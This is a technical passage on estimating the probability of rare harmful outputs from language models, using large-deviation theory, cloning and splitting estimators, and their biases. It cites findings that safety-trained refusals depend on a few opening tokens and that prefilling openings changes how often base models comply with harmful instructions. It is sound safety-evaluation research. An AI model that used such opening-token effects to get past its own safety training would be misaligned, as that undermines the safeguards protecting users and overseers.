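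Copies can be slow to diverge, though. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at each step, two copies stay identical for about 50 tokens on average. Copies that share a random seed never diverge, and it is easy to give them the same seed by mistake when generating in batches.

The method fails with deterministic decoding, because at temperature 0 all clones write the same tokens and the population is effectively a single completion. Giardinà and colleagues faced this problem with their bouncing particle, whose motion is deterministic. They gave each clone a small random kick before every interval and checked that the results were stable as the kicks became smaller. If the kicks were too weak, most clones stayed too close together and the results were unreliable. The equivalent for a language model would be to raise the temperature slightly, but this changes p itself.

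Splitting works with deterministic decoding if the randomness lies in the input. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often a random input makes a small model rank one particular token highest. They represent the input by the model's internal activations, fit a probability distribution to those activations, and alter the copies with a Markov chain that follows the fitted distribution. Even idealised splitting would then be unbiased only for the fitted distribution, so any mismatch between that distribution and the real activations carries over into the estimate.

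### Scores on unfinished text

Cloning copies a partial completion according to its score so far, but the completion's probability in the tilted ensemble also depends on the score still to come, V(u). Giardinà and colleagues point out that the configurations in a run are typical of the end of a rare history, not its middle. For text, this means that the clones at token 50 are not a representative sample of how tilted completions begin, unless the score so far predicts the rest well.

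If harm shows only in the last sentence, every weight is 1 until then. The algorithm then amounts to direct sampling, and resampling with replacement makes the estimate worse by discarding clones at random. A misleading score does more damage. Suppose the legal warning that opened the fake-passport answer lowers the score by 3, with λ = 1. Each clone that writes the warning gets a weight of exp(−3) ≈ 0.05. If the other clones have weights near 1, about 19 in 20 of the clones with the warning disappear before they reach the instructions. Each survivor counts about 20 times as much in the final estimate, which keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it vary widely between runs.

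Splitting finished completions can still have this problem, even though it never scores partial text. Its alteration step keeps the opening of a completion and generates the rest again, which does better than starting from scratch only if the openings it keeps make a high final score more likely.

Learned twist functions could be a better guide, but Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary samples provide little useful data for training them. At p = 10⁻⁶, only about one completion in a million is a positive example, so collecting the training data this way is as slow as estimating p directly.

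## Bias and variance of population estimates

A cloning run estimates Z(λ) without bias, but the rate function depends on the logarithm of Z(λ), which the run tends to underestimate. Converting the result back into a probability then magnifies every error in the exponent.

### The logarithm of a noisy average

If the estimate Ẑ from one run is equally likely to be 0.5Z or 1.5Z, its average is exactly Z. The logarithms of these two values are ln Z − 0.69 and ln Z + 0.41, which average to ln Z − 0.14. For any noisy positive estimate, the average of the logarithm is below the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm falls more when the estimate is too low than it rises when the estimate is too high by the same amount.

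In cloning, Ẑ is a product with one factor per round, so ln Ẑ is a sum of many small terms and often follows a bell curve. Guevara Hidalgo, Nemoto and Lecomte (2016), in *Finite-Time and -Size Scalings in the Evaluation of Large Deviation Functions*, found this shape in 10,000 runs of a simple model. Ẑ is then log-normal. If ln Ẑ has standard deviation τ, the average of Ẑ is exp(average of ln Ẑ + τ²/2). Since the average of Ẑ is Z,

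average of ln Ẑ = ln Z − τ²/2

For τ = 2 the shortfall is 2, so the typical run is too low by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and about 84% of runs fall below the true value. A few very high runs make up the difference. Half of the average comes from the 2.3% of runs that are at least 7.4 times the true value.

In the earlier toy example (100 tokens, each bad with probability 0.1, and λ ≈ 1.35), τ is about 2 with only 11 clones. With 1,000 clones, τ is about 0.21 and the typical run is only 2% low. The estimate of the harm probability is also a noisy positive number, so even without taking its logarithm, typical runs tend to underestimate the harm probability, which is the worse direction to err in for safety work.

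Averaging the Ẑ values before taking the logarithm does not always reduce the error. Guevara Hidalgo and colleagues compared it with taking the logarithms first on a model with a known answer, using 500 runs of 100 clones. Averaging first was more accurate at a weak tilt, but the errors were comparable at a stronger tilt. This is probably because a stronger tilt makes Ẑ vary more between runs, so the average depends on rare high values that a set of 500 runs may not contain.

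### Population size and run length

Nemoto and colleagues distinguish two errors in an estimate of ψ(λ). The systematic error is what remains after averaging the estimates from a very large number of runs, and the stochastic error is the scatter between runs. For Markov systems with a finite number of states, they derive that the systematic error is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of clones. The variance between runs shrinks as 1/(NT), where T is the run length, so a longer run reduces the scatter in the estimates but leaves the population bias unchanged. The finite run length adds another error, proportional to 1/T.

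A probability at a fixed length depends on ln Z, which is T times the per-token figure. The bias and variance of ln Z both scale as T/N. If the weights are equally uneven at every token, a 500-token answer needs about five times as many clones as a 100-token answer for the same relative error in Z(λ).

Guevara Hidalgo and colleagues tested the 1/N and 1/T laws with a different version of the algorithm, which the theory does not cover. Their first model was a single site that switches between empty and occupied, with the number of switches as the score. Both laws fitted well for populations of 10 to 1,000 clones, and a long run with few clones sometimes gave a better estimate than a much shorter run with many. The second model was the contact process, a simple model of infection, on a ring of six sites. Infected sites recover at rate 1, and healthy sites become infected at rate 0.1 plus 1.75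 for each infected neighbour.

They then used the two laws to extrapolate to an infinite population and an infinite run:

1. For each population size from 20 to 200 in steps of 20, average the estimate of ψ over 1,000 runs and record how it changes up to time 100.
2. For each population size, fit the curve A_N + B_N/t to these averages. A_N is the estimate for an infinitely long run.
3. Fit A + C/N to the ten values of A_N. A is the final estimate.

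For the six-site contact process, the extrapolated value was closer to the exact ψ over a wide range of tilts than the usual estimate from 200 clones at time 100. Guevara Hidalgo and colleagues also recommend using the fits to test convergence, since there is no good reason to trust the extrapolated value if a run does not show the 1/t and 1/N pattern.

In the toy example, ψ is 0.2513, and the average estimate is about 0.2491 with 100 clones and 0.2502 with 200. The correction doubles the 200-clone average and subtracts the 100-clone average, which gives 0.2513. But if both sizes get the same number of runs, the corrected estimate has six times the variance of the 200-clone estimate alone, so it helps only when bias is a larger problem than variance.

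Step 2 does not suit a harm probability because it estimates the limit of infinite length. The probability for a 100-token answer requires ln Z at 100 tokens, including the opening's contribution. The same objection applies to a correction in Guevara Hidalgo's thesis for the version of cloning that lets the population grow. Chance in the first few copying events puts some populations permanently ahead, so he shifts the runs in time to line them up before measuring their growth rate. This improves the estimate of the growth rate but removes an offset that is part of Z(λ).

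### Where the scaling breaks down

Guevara Hidalgo (2017), in *Breakdown of the Finite-Time and -Population Scalings of the Large Deviation Function*, repeated the contact-process test on rings of up to 100 sites. He replaced the two laws with t^(−α) and N^(−β) and fitted the exponents, which should both be 1. The papers in this series weight histories by exp(−s × score), so positive s favours histories with few changes.

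At 100 sites and s = −0.1, both exponents were close to 1. At s = 0.2, the time exponent fell to about 0.7 and the population exponent to about −0.16. A negative exponent means that the fitted estimates move apart as the population grows. Between these tilts, the population exponent stayed near 1 up to a certain s, then fell and became negative. The extrapolation methods agreed while the population exponent was near 1 and diverged once it fell.

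Guevara Hidalgo concludes that the estimate has no limiting value in the last range. That seems too strong, because he used at most 200 clones, and in theory the estimate converges for finite Markov systems when the population is large enough. A safer conclusion is that 20 to 200 clones are too few to show any sign of convergence for 100 interacting sites. Either way, someone limited to 200 clones cannot count on the estimate converging in this range.

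The problem appears near a dynamical phase transition, an abrupt switch between active and inactive histories like the one in the glass models. He suggests that the transition causes the problem but does not establish this. A chat model that either refuses or complies may have a similar switch, and a text has far more possible states than a ring of 100 sites. So good scaling on a small model or with a weak tilt is weak evidence of good scaling in a harder case.

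### The linearisation limit

A simpler way to estimate Z(λ) is to draw M ordinary completions and average exp(λ × score) over them. *Estimating large deviation rate functions* (2015) proves that such estimates converge as the sample grows, but the sample size needed depends heavily on λ. In *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014) worked out the range of λ over which a given sample gives reliable estimates.

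When λ is large, one sample outweighs all the others combined, and the estimate becomes

ln Ẑ(λ) ≈ λ × (largest score in the sample) − ln M

This is a straight line in λ, whatever the true curve looks like. Its slope is the largest sampled score, so the line gives no information about rarer scores.

For a Gaussian score with standard deviation σ, the average of exp(λ × score) comes mostly from scores about λσ² above the mean, while the largest of M samples lies roughly σ√(2 ln M) above it. The two meet at the critical tilt:

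λ_c ≈ √(2 ln M)/σ

Rohwer and colleagues give the growth of the largest score as √(ln M), where M is the number of samples, and omit the constant factor. With that factor included, 10⁴ samples reach scores 4.3 standard deviations above the mean and 10⁶ samples reach 5.3, so taking a hundred times as many samples adds about one standard deviation. These figures are slightly too high, since the largest of 10⁴ Gaussian samples is typically 3.8 standard deviations above the mean and the largest of 10⁶ is about 4.8.

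Standard errors are reliable only below λ_c/2, because the variance of exp(λ × score) depends on Z(2λ), so estimating it requires twice the tilt. Between λ_c/2 and λ_c the estimate still converges, but its errors are not normally distributed, and Rohwer and colleagues recommend measuring the scatter between repeated samples instead of using standard errors. Above λ_c the estimate does not converge. In the Gaussian case with 10⁴ samples, the true relative error is about 10% at λ_c/2 and about 10,000% at λ_c.

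The reliability of the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the tail. If the probability of high scores falls off exponentially, λ_c is a constant, and more samples do not extend the range. If it falls off as a power law, the true Z(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, though any finite sample gives a finite estimate. Scores with fixed bounds are the easy case, because the true curve itself becomes a straight line. Rohwer and colleagues get good results from 20 samples for a yes-or-no variable with probability 0.4. A harm verdict is also a yes-or-no variable, but with p = 10⁻⁶ even 20,000 samples will almost certainly all be zeros.

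We can find the limit without knowing the distribution by splitting the data into several sets, computing the slope of ln Ẑ(λ) for each, and plotting the standard error of the slope against λ. The error rises steeply as λ approaches λ_c, then levels off because the slope in each set has become that set's largest score. *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit* (2023) uses the peak of this error to mark the range of tilts considered reliable for measurements of work and heat.

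Cloning has the same problem if too many tokens pass between resampling steps, because each step averages exponentials over N clones. In the toy example, the squared relative error of Z(λ) rises from 44/N to 106/N with resampling every 5 tokens, 385/N with every 10, and about 39,000/N with every 25. Running the judge less often would save far less compute here than the extra clones needed to offset the error would use.

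### When blocks are independent

Rohwer and colleagues describe a large exception to the sampling limit. If the score is a sum and the trajectory splits into nearly independent blocks, one can estimate the generating function of a single block and multiply it across blocks. The number of samples needed for a fixed relative error in the probability then grows roughly as the square of the trajectory's length instead of exponentially.

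In the toy example, one hundred ordinary completions contain 10,000 tokens, enough to measure the rate of bad tokens as 0.1 with a standard error of 0.003. The resulting error in ψ(1.35), and hence in I(0.3), is about 0.0067. Over 100 tokens, this becomes an error of 0.67 in the exponent, or a factor of about two in the probability. A hundred completions are therefore enough to estimate the leading exponential term for an event with a probability of 2.45×10⁻⁸. The correction for evenly spaced scores can supply the missing factor of 8.5.

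All of the gain comes from assuming that the tokens are independent. Without additive structure, Rohwer and colleagues find no real advantage over direct sampling, because the required sample size again grows exponentially.

### From the exponent to the probability

Since I(a) = λa − ψ(λ) at the best λ, an estimate of ψ that is too low by δ makes the estimate of I too high by δ, and exp(−T I) too low by a factor of exp(Tδ). For δ = 0.02 and T = 100, this factor is e² ≈ 7.4, the same as in the log-normal case. The table gives the factor for other values of δ and T.

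| Error per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.005 | 1.6 | 12 | 150 |
| 0.02 | 7.4 | 22,000 | 490 million |

A graph of ψ or I can therefore look accurate even when the probability estimate is useless. An error of 0.02 in ψ is 8% of its value in the toy example, and about the width of a thick line on many plots. To estimate the probability of a 100-token event to within 10%, ψ has to be accurate to within 0.001.

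The average score a at a given tilt is also an estimate, with an error of its own. Rohwer and colleagues combine the two:

error in I = √(λ² × (error in a)² + (error in ψ)²)

They say this probably overstates the error. The reason is that the slope of I at a is λ, so an error in a mostly moves the point along the true curve. To first order, the distance between the estimated point and the curve depends only on the error in ψ.

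The logarithm bias and the linearisation limit both lower the estimate of ψ, so rare events look rarer than they are. For an average score higher than any in the sample, the estimated rate function is infinite and the estimated probability is zero.

### Feedback control

More clones reduce all of these errors, but some systems require an impractically large number. Nemoto, Bouchet and colleagues (2016), in *Population dynamics method with a multi-canonical feedback control*, trace the problem to a mismatch between the distribution of states among all clones during the run and the distribution among only those clones that have descendants at the end. At any state, the ratio of the second distribution to the first is the expected number of surviving descendants of a clone in that state.

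The number of descendants a clone has in the final population averages 1, since the population size N is constant. If this number varies widely, a few clones in unusual states have to supply most of the final population. No clone can have more than N descendants, so a run is in error when the required number exceeds N. Averaging the logarithms of repeated runs does not remove this error.

The test case is a particle moving randomly in a valley. The feedback method runs the cloning algorithm once, compares the two distributions, and adds a force that pushes the particle towards states with many surviving descendants. It adjusts the weights to compensate for the force, so the answer stays the same for a large enough population, and then repeats. Under one tilt, two rounds reduced the variance of the expected number of descendants from 0.33 to 0.0064. The force came from a polynomial with four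 coefficients, which was enough for this reduction even though it cannot represent the ideal force exactly.

The benefit was greatest when the noise was weak. The number of clones that plain cloning needs then grows exponentially as the noise shrinks, and below a certain noise level its estimates converged very poorly, while the controlled version still gave the correct value. In a language model, the closest equivalent of weak noise is a low sampling temperature, or a stretch of text where one token has nearly all the probability at each step.

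For text, the expected number of surviving descendants is proportional to V(u), the expected weight still to come after a partial completion u. Feedback is therefore a way of learning a twist function from the family tree of an earlier run. Given any positive guess g(u) for V(u), with g = 1 for finished text, one can use the weight

w = exp(λ × change in score) × g(new text)/g(old text)

and multiply the final estimate by g(empty text). The g factors cancel along each completion, so the estimate remains unbiased, and a good g keeps promising openings in the population. Changing the token probabilities as well would be closer to adding a force, and would require another factor for the ratio of the original probabilities to the new ones. The difficulty is that partial completions hardly ever repeat, so g has to generalise from features of the text, whereas the particle in the valley has only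 one coordinate.

### Guided dynamics

Sampling with a Markov chain still requires a guide, as cloning does. Ray, Chan and Limmer (2017), in *Importance sampling large deviations in nonequilibrium steady states*, compared cloning with transition path sampling, which uses a Markov chain, and found that both lose efficiency exponentially as the tilt grows. They do so because the system's natural trajectories overlap very little with the ones that matter under the tilt. This small overlap makes acceptance probabilities tiny in the Markov chain and the variance of the weights huge in cloning.

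In *Exact fluctuations of nonequilibrium steady states from approximate auxiliary dynamics* (2017), the same researchers add a guiding function to cloning. They calculate the guide from a simplified version of the model instead of learning it from earlier runs. They measure success by the share of clones that remain independent of one another. For a single driven particle, the number of correlated clones grew exponentially with the tilt without a guide, but levelled off with a crude one. With the exact guide, all the clones kept equal weights and stayed independent.

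The next test used particles hopping along a line of eight sites. A guide that treated each site separately raised the share of independent clones by a factor of 40, and guides that treated neighbouring sites together did better. On a 12 × 12 grid, the gain was only a factor of two to four, including at tilts where the particles bunch into a travelling wave, which the simplified model describes badly. These results suggest that a rough guide helps, but that the benefit may be modest in large systems, where an accurate guide is hard to build. A long text is probably more like the grid than the line of eight sites.

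### Checking a population run

The basic check is to repeat the run independently, because clones within one run share ancestors and their scatter understates the error. The spread across runs can be measured by τ, the standard deviation of ln Ẑ or of the logarithm of the estimated probability. If τ is 0.3, the typical run is about 4% low by the log-normal formula. If τ is 2, enlarging the population is better than adding runs. In the toy example, the average of ten 11-clone runs has a relative error of about 230%, while a single 110-clone run has one of about 70%. Some repeats are still necessary at the larger size, because τ can't be estimated from a single run.

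Doubling N tests for bias. If the 1/N law holds, each doubling halves the remaining shortfall in ln Z, so the typical estimate rises by smaller and smaller steps. In the toy example, it rises by a factor of about 2.7 from 11 to 22 clones, and by about 1% from 1,000 to 2,000. Steps that do not shrink suggest that the run is in the range where the scaling fails. Agreement between two sizes is weaker evidence, because both runs can miss the same rare event. If harm requires an opening that occurs once in 100,000 samples, nearly all runs with 1,000 or 2,000 clones will miss it and give similar estimates.

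Nemoto and colleagues also count, for each moment in a run, how many of the clones alive then have descendants at the end. For a language model, this is the number of distinct beginnings, up to a given token, that the final completions come from. If the count is 3 at the tenth token, all the run's information about openings comes from three openings, even if the final population contains 1,000 different completions. Resampling loses ancestors even when all the weights are equal, so the count is most informative when compared with the count from a run with λ = 0 and the same resampling schedule.

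Reporting the median of the runs alongside their mean shows the skew. For a log-normal estimate, the mean is exp(τ²/2) times the median, so a ratio of 7.4 corresponds to τ = 2. The mean is unbiased, but with few runs it is usually too low, like the median. At τ = 2, half of the true average comes from runs with very high estimates, and a set of ten runs has a 79% chance of containing none of them. The mean and median of those ten runs can then be fairly close even though both are well below the true value.

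## Whether the large-deviation assumptions hold for language models

Reweighting at a fixed length is valid for any language model, but a rate function can predict probabilities at other lengths only if the text behaves like the systems that large-deviation theory describes. *Giant leaps and long excursions* (Jack and Harris, 2020) lists four conditions that together guarantee a smooth, strictly convex rate function. The next state must depend only on the present one. The transition probabilities must not change over time. There must be finitely many states, with a route from any state to any other and no fixed cycle. Each step's contribution to the score must depend only on the states before and after it.

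These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a language model that doesn't meet one of them might still have a usable rate function. For text, they amount to five assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning for text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Additive score | Each token adds its own contribution | True of word counts and log-probability, false of a verdict |
| Fading memory | Early tokens stop mattering after a while | Doubtful, especially for refusals |
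| Stationary process | Token 10 and token 400 follow the same statistics | False at the opening and at the end |
| Long trajectories | Answers are much longer than the memory | Usually false |
| Smooth generating function | ψ(λ) has no kinks | False if two kinds of answer compete |

### A Markov chain with too many states

Formally, a language model can meet the first condition. Its context window holds a fixed maximum number of tokens, so the window's contents can serve as the state. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show that a model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens is a Markov chain with roughly V^K states. They also prove that the chain converges to a unique stationary distribution from any starting text. If the model generated text forever, dropping the oldest token whenever the window was full, an additive score would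 have a rate function.

This limit says nothing about answers of ordinary length. For GPT-3, whose window holds 2,048 tokens, Zekri and colleagues count about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero transitions. Their bound on the distance from the stationary distribution after n tokens is

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of going from one full window to another in K steps. Each such move writes one particular sequence of 2,048 tokens. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to one, so the smallest is at most 1/V^K, or about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸. The bound therefore starts to fall noticeably only after something like 10⁹⁶²⁸ windows.

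The chain may converge far faster than a worst-case bound implies. But a 500-token answer to a short query does not fill the context window, so each state it visits is a longer text than the last and no state recurs. Even a tiny chain can converge slowly. Zekri and colleagues trained a model with a two-token vocabulary and a three-token window, which has 14 states. At temperature 1 it took 300 steps to converge, and at temperature 0.2 it had not converged after a million.

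A large number of states does not by itself rule out the large-deviation assumptions. How fast the influence of a text's opening fades matters more. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses n-gram models, which choose each token based only on the previous n − 1. Such a model is a Markov chain on these short contexts, and under the usual conditions their frequencies in one long text settle to fixed values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and n = 3, there are 2.5 billion contexts, but each token depends only on the previous two, so the influence of the opening may fade quickly.

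Another drawback of the infinite limit for safety work is that it would remove differences in risk between queries. Harris and Touchette (2009), in *Current fluctuations in stochastic systems with long-range memory*, note that in a finite system that explores all its states, the rate function does not depend on the starting state. For a language model the starting state is the query, so every query would have the same rate function in the limit. That includes the two wordings of the xenophobia question, although Angell and colleagues estimate that one is about two million times as likely as the other to get a harmful answer.

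### Answers that end

Chat models stop writing, and after the end marker nothing more adds to the score. Suppose each token is bad with probability 0.1 and the answer ends after any given token with probability 1/300. Answers still running after T tokens contribute [(299/300)(0.9 + 0.1e^λ)]^T to Z(λ). This grows with T only when λ is above about 0.033, so

ψ(λ) = max(0, ln[(299/300)(0.9 + 0.1e^λ)])

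This function has a kink at λ ≈ 0.033. The tilted ensemble consists of answers that end normally below the kink and answers that never end above it. A maximum length removes the endless answers, but also the limit that defines ψ.

One could instead analyse answers of exactly 100 tokens, then exactly 200, and combine the results using the distribution of lengths, but length and content are related. If most short answers are refusals, the 100-token and 400-token answers are different kinds of text, and a trend across lengths mixes the two. Dorman and colleagues used a fixed length, which avoids this problem but doesn't show how the probabilities change with length.

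### Early commitment

Refusals are the best evidence of lasting memory. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then fixed the first words of the answer in the base models, which have had no safety training. Without a fixed opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Both figures fell to about 14% when the answer began with "I apologize", and to 2.1% and 1.0% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". A few words can thus determine the rest of an answer, and this effect builds up over several tokens.

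Safety training seems to exploit this. Qi and colleagues compared the chat models' predictions with those of the base models on a set of harmful answers, and found that the predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how confidently two Llama base models predict the next token in existing answers to 256 harmful instructions. Each instruction had one refusal and one harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. The opening therefore has different statistics from the rest, so the answer as a whole is not stationary. The levelling off is more encouraging, because it suggests that text of one kind may be roughly stationary after the opening.

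Training affects where in the text a model commits to a decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request before it replies. Its safety training affects the whole deliberation, but the reply is largely determined once the model has stated its decision, so the switch still occurs, but later in the text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training scheme with a standard one. The paper's measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 averages 9.0 across models for the staged scheme and 3.3 for the standard one.

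Some evidence suggests that models could also change course partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signal that an answer is harmful gets stronger as the answer continues. The signal is clear only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, so it may have little effect on ordinary generation. If the signal did affect generation, the rest of the answer would depend less on its first few tokens.

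*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) provides a way to measure commitment. It treats a model's outputs as a mixture of types, such as safe and unsafe, and shows that generation can settle on a type within a narrow "critical window". To find the window, one cuts a finished answer at some point, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the type has changed. For harmful answers, one would plot the share that stay harmful against the position of the cut, and a sudden rise would mark the window. The paper's experiments on chat models used mathematics and reasoning problems, where the windows often coincided with mistakes, so the results do not show where refusals are decided.

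### A constructed refusal switch

A made-up example shows how much damage one early decision can do. Take the toy model in which each token is bad with probability 0.1, and add a switch. With probability 10⁻⁶, the first token commits the model to a second mode, where each token is bad with probability 0.5. An answer is harmful if at least 30% of its tokens are bad. Almost every 100-token answer in the second mode is harmful, so

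p ≈ 10⁻⁶ + 2.45×10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.02×10⁻⁶

A sample of 10,000 ordinary answers has a 99% chance of containing none from the second mode. The tokens in the sample will look independent, because the switch gives any two tokens a correlation of only 1.8×10⁻⁶, far too small to notice. Measuring how correlations fade in typical text would therefore not reveal the second mode.

The obvious next step is to compute the rate function from the measured bad-token rate of 0.1 and extrapolate.

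| Tokens | True probability | Rate function alone | With the correction for evenly spaced scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.8×10⁻⁴ | 2.1×10⁻³ | 4.0×10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 1.02×10⁻⁶ | 2.1×10⁻⁷ | 2.5×10⁻⁸ |
| 200 | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | 4.5×10⁻¹⁴ | 3.7×10⁻¹⁵ |
| 400 | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | 2.0×10⁻²⁷ | 1.2×10⁻²⁸ |

At 40 tokens, the corrected estimate is very accurate because ordinary answers still produce nearly all the harm. At 400 tokens, it is too low by a factor of about 10²² because the true probability stops falling once the second mode dominates.

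Knowing the exact rate function would not help. The switch contributes ln(10⁻⁶)/T per token to the exponent, which vanishes as T grows. ψ(λ) is therefore the same as in the earlier example where a coin toss chose the mode, and the rate for "at least 30% bad" is zero. The zero rate is correct because the probability does not decay with length, but it gives an estimate of exp(−T × 0) = 1 for a probability of 10⁻⁶.

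Cloning fails differently, because its estimate depends on whether any clone enters the second mode at the first token. With 1,000 clones, this happens in about one run in 1,000. The other runs produce only ordinary text and give estimates of about 2.45×10⁻⁸, some 40 times too low. The runs that include the second mode give about 10⁻³ on average, roughly 1,000 times too high. The estimator is provably unbiased, so the mean over all runs is exactly right, but estimating that mean would take thousands of runs, which few people would do.

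The error in Z(λ) is much larger. At λ = 1.35, the value that suits ordinary text, the true tilted ensemble lies almost entirely in the second mode and has about 79 bad tokens per answer. A typical run has about 30 and underestimates Z(λ) by a factor of about 4×10²¹. Its estimate of the harm probability is off by a factor of only 40 because the answers it misses, though they dominate Z(λ), have a total probability of 10⁻⁶.

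### Two phases in one ensemble

In the switch example with 100 tokens, the two modes are equally common in the tilted ensemble at λ ≈ 0.33. Half the completions have about 13 bad tokens and half have about 58, with almost none near 30. Raising λ from 0.28 to 0.37 increases the higher mode's share from 10% to 90%. With 400 tokens, the modes are equally common at λ ≈ 0.085. As the length grows, this value approaches zero and the shift between modes happens over a narrower range of λ.

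This is a dynamical phase transition like the one in the glass models, and finding both kinds of trajectory at one tilt is called phase coexistence. Guevara Hidalgo describes how, at such a transition, the large-deviation function stops being smooth in the infinite-time limit. Oakes and colleagues study another example, a square grid completely covered by dominoes, in which neighbouring parallel pairs can flip. When the tilt acts on the number of flips, a large grid has an abrupt transition at exactly zero tilt. They warn that path sampling and cloning can converge slowly near such transitions.

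The reweighting formula still holds at a phase transition. About 3,000 independent draws from the tilted ensemble at λ = 0.33 would estimate p to within roughly 10%. Those draws are hard to get because the cut-and-regrow chain rarely replaces the first token and would propose the second mode only about once in 10⁸ steps. Dorman and colleagues recommend placing tilts closer together near a phase transition, where the ensemble changes drastically from one tilt to the next. Closer spacing keeps the ensembles at neighbouring tilts overlapping, but it does not help a chain that never reaches the other phase.

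A useful check is to start a second chain from a known harmful answer at a strong tilt and lower the tilt in steps. If this chain and the usual one have different average scores at the same λ, at least one of them has not crossed between the phases.

The TinyStories experiment shows something like a second phase. Among most of the stories, those that are harder to read tend to be slightly less probable under the model. But a separate group of completions is extremely hard to read and highly probable, and these are often the repetition loops in which the chains got stuck. Since the model is likely to continue a loop once it has started, looping may be the most likely way for a long text to reach an extreme average, even if short samples contain no loops.

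Dorman and colleagues also found that their score distributions were strongly non-Gaussian, which they attribute to correlations between tokens. This is weaker evidence of correlations than it sounds, because independent tokens can also produce non-Gaussian scores. In the toy model without a switch, the tokens are independent, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives a probability of 4×10⁻¹¹ for at least 30 bad tokens, about 600 times too low. The readability index is also a combination of ratios, not a sum over tokens, so it need not be Gaussian even without correlations.

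### Large deviations with memory

Physicists have worked out what lasting memory does to rate functions in simpler systems. Harris and Touchette consider a particle that hops to the right at a rate equal to a constant, a, times its average speed so far. If a is below 1, the probability that the average speed is near j after time t behaves as

P ≈ exp(−j t₀^a t^(1−a))

where t₀ is the time at which the observation starts. The exponent grows as t^(1−a) instead of t. With a = 0.5, making the trajectory four times as long only doubles the exponent, so a probability of 10⁻³ becomes 10⁻⁶ and not the 10⁻¹² that the standard theory would predict. If a is above 1, the average speed keeps growing and there is no large-deviation principle at all.

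In their second example, the system hops forward and backward at rates proportional to how active it has been. With constants of 0.4 for forward hops and 0.2 for backward ones, the exponent for a forward average grows as t^0.4 and the exponent for a backward average grows as t. Simulations agree well with this. Extrapolating with the standard theory in such a system could work for one tail and fail badly for the other.

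Jack and Harris explain how such fluctuations arise. Their main example is the "elephant" random walk, which steps +1 or −1 and is more likely to step in the direction it has taken more often. If q is the average of all its steps so far, the next step is +1 with probability (1 + aq)/2. When a is above ½, the rate function generally stops being smooth at q = 0.

The most likely way for this walk to end with an unusual average is to start with a long run in one direction, whose effect persists through the walk's memory. After a run of length τ, the average decays only as (τ/t)^(1−a). With a = 0.7, a run that fills the first 1.8% of a long walk is enough to leave an expected average of 0.3 at the end. Without memory, the run would have to fill 30%.

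If the walk's steps can be any size, a few very large early steps have the same effect. The exponent then grows more slowly than the length of the walk, as in Harris and Touchette's example.

Jack and Harris derive a general lower bound from this. A rare average is at least about as likely as any early excursion from which the process would drift to that average on its own. The refusal switch is an extreme case because the excursion is a single token whose effect never wears off, so the bound is about 10⁻⁶ at every length. The bound applies to a language model if harm is likely after some opening, even if the model does not follow the elephant random walk's formula.

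Finding one risky opening gives only a lower bound on p, because some other route to a harmful output could be even more likely.

Large-deviation theory can still apply to some processes with memory. Pamulaparthy and Harris (2026), in *Memory-induced active particle ratchets*, calculate the large deviations of a particle whose next move depends on how long it has waited at its current site. This waiting time resets after every move, so older history stops affecting the particle, although phase transitions remain possible. Harris (2015), in *Fluctuations in interacting particle systems with memory*, predicts how the large-deviation exponent scales with time in systems of many particles.

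Pamulaparthy and Harris (2025), in *Towards neural reinforcement learning for large deviations in nonequilibrium systems with memory*, train neural networks to estimate ψ for systems with memory. They caution that the large-deviation principle may take a different form or not hold in such systems, and that the starting state must include the history before observation began. Their method requires a process that settles into a stationary state. They leave to future work the cases where early behaviour can influence the process indefinitely, and these are the cases most like a chat model committing to refuse or comply.

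### Testing an extrapolation

Everything that treats one length at a time survives these problems, including the reweighting identity and the unbiasedness of the cloning estimate. Predictions from one length to another do not follow from either, so each needs its own test. A simple one fits the probability at several short lengths and predicts it at a longer one:

1. Choose an additive score and a threshold for its per-token average, and use direct sampling to estimate the probability p(T) of reaching the threshold at, say, 20, 40 and 60 tokens.
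2. Fit ln p(T) = C − ½ ln T − I × T, where C and I are constants. The middle term is the slow correction that the rate function leaves out.
3. Use the fit to predict the probability at 100 tokens.
4. Estimate that probability by direct sampling and compare.

When scores are evenly spaced, the threshold should come to a whole number at every length, as 30% does here. Otherwise, rounding makes the probability jump from one length to the next.

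In the toy model without a switch, a fit to the exact probabilities at the three short lengths predicts a probability of 2.54×10⁻⁸ at 100 tokens, within 4% of the true value. With the switch, the fit predicts 2.9×10⁻⁸, but the true value is 1.02×10⁻⁶. Three million direct samples from the model with the switch would contain about three harmful answers on average, while the fit predicts 0.09. There is a 95% chance that the samples would contain at least one harmful answer, which would be strong evidence against the fit.

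The held-out length has to be long enough to reveal the switch. If the test had stopped at 60 tokens, the switch would have changed the true probability by only 7%, and the fit would have looked sound. The held-out estimate also has to come from a method that can find the second mode. A cloning run with 1,000 clones would probably miss it and give an estimate of 2.45×10⁻⁸, which would seem to confirm the prediction.

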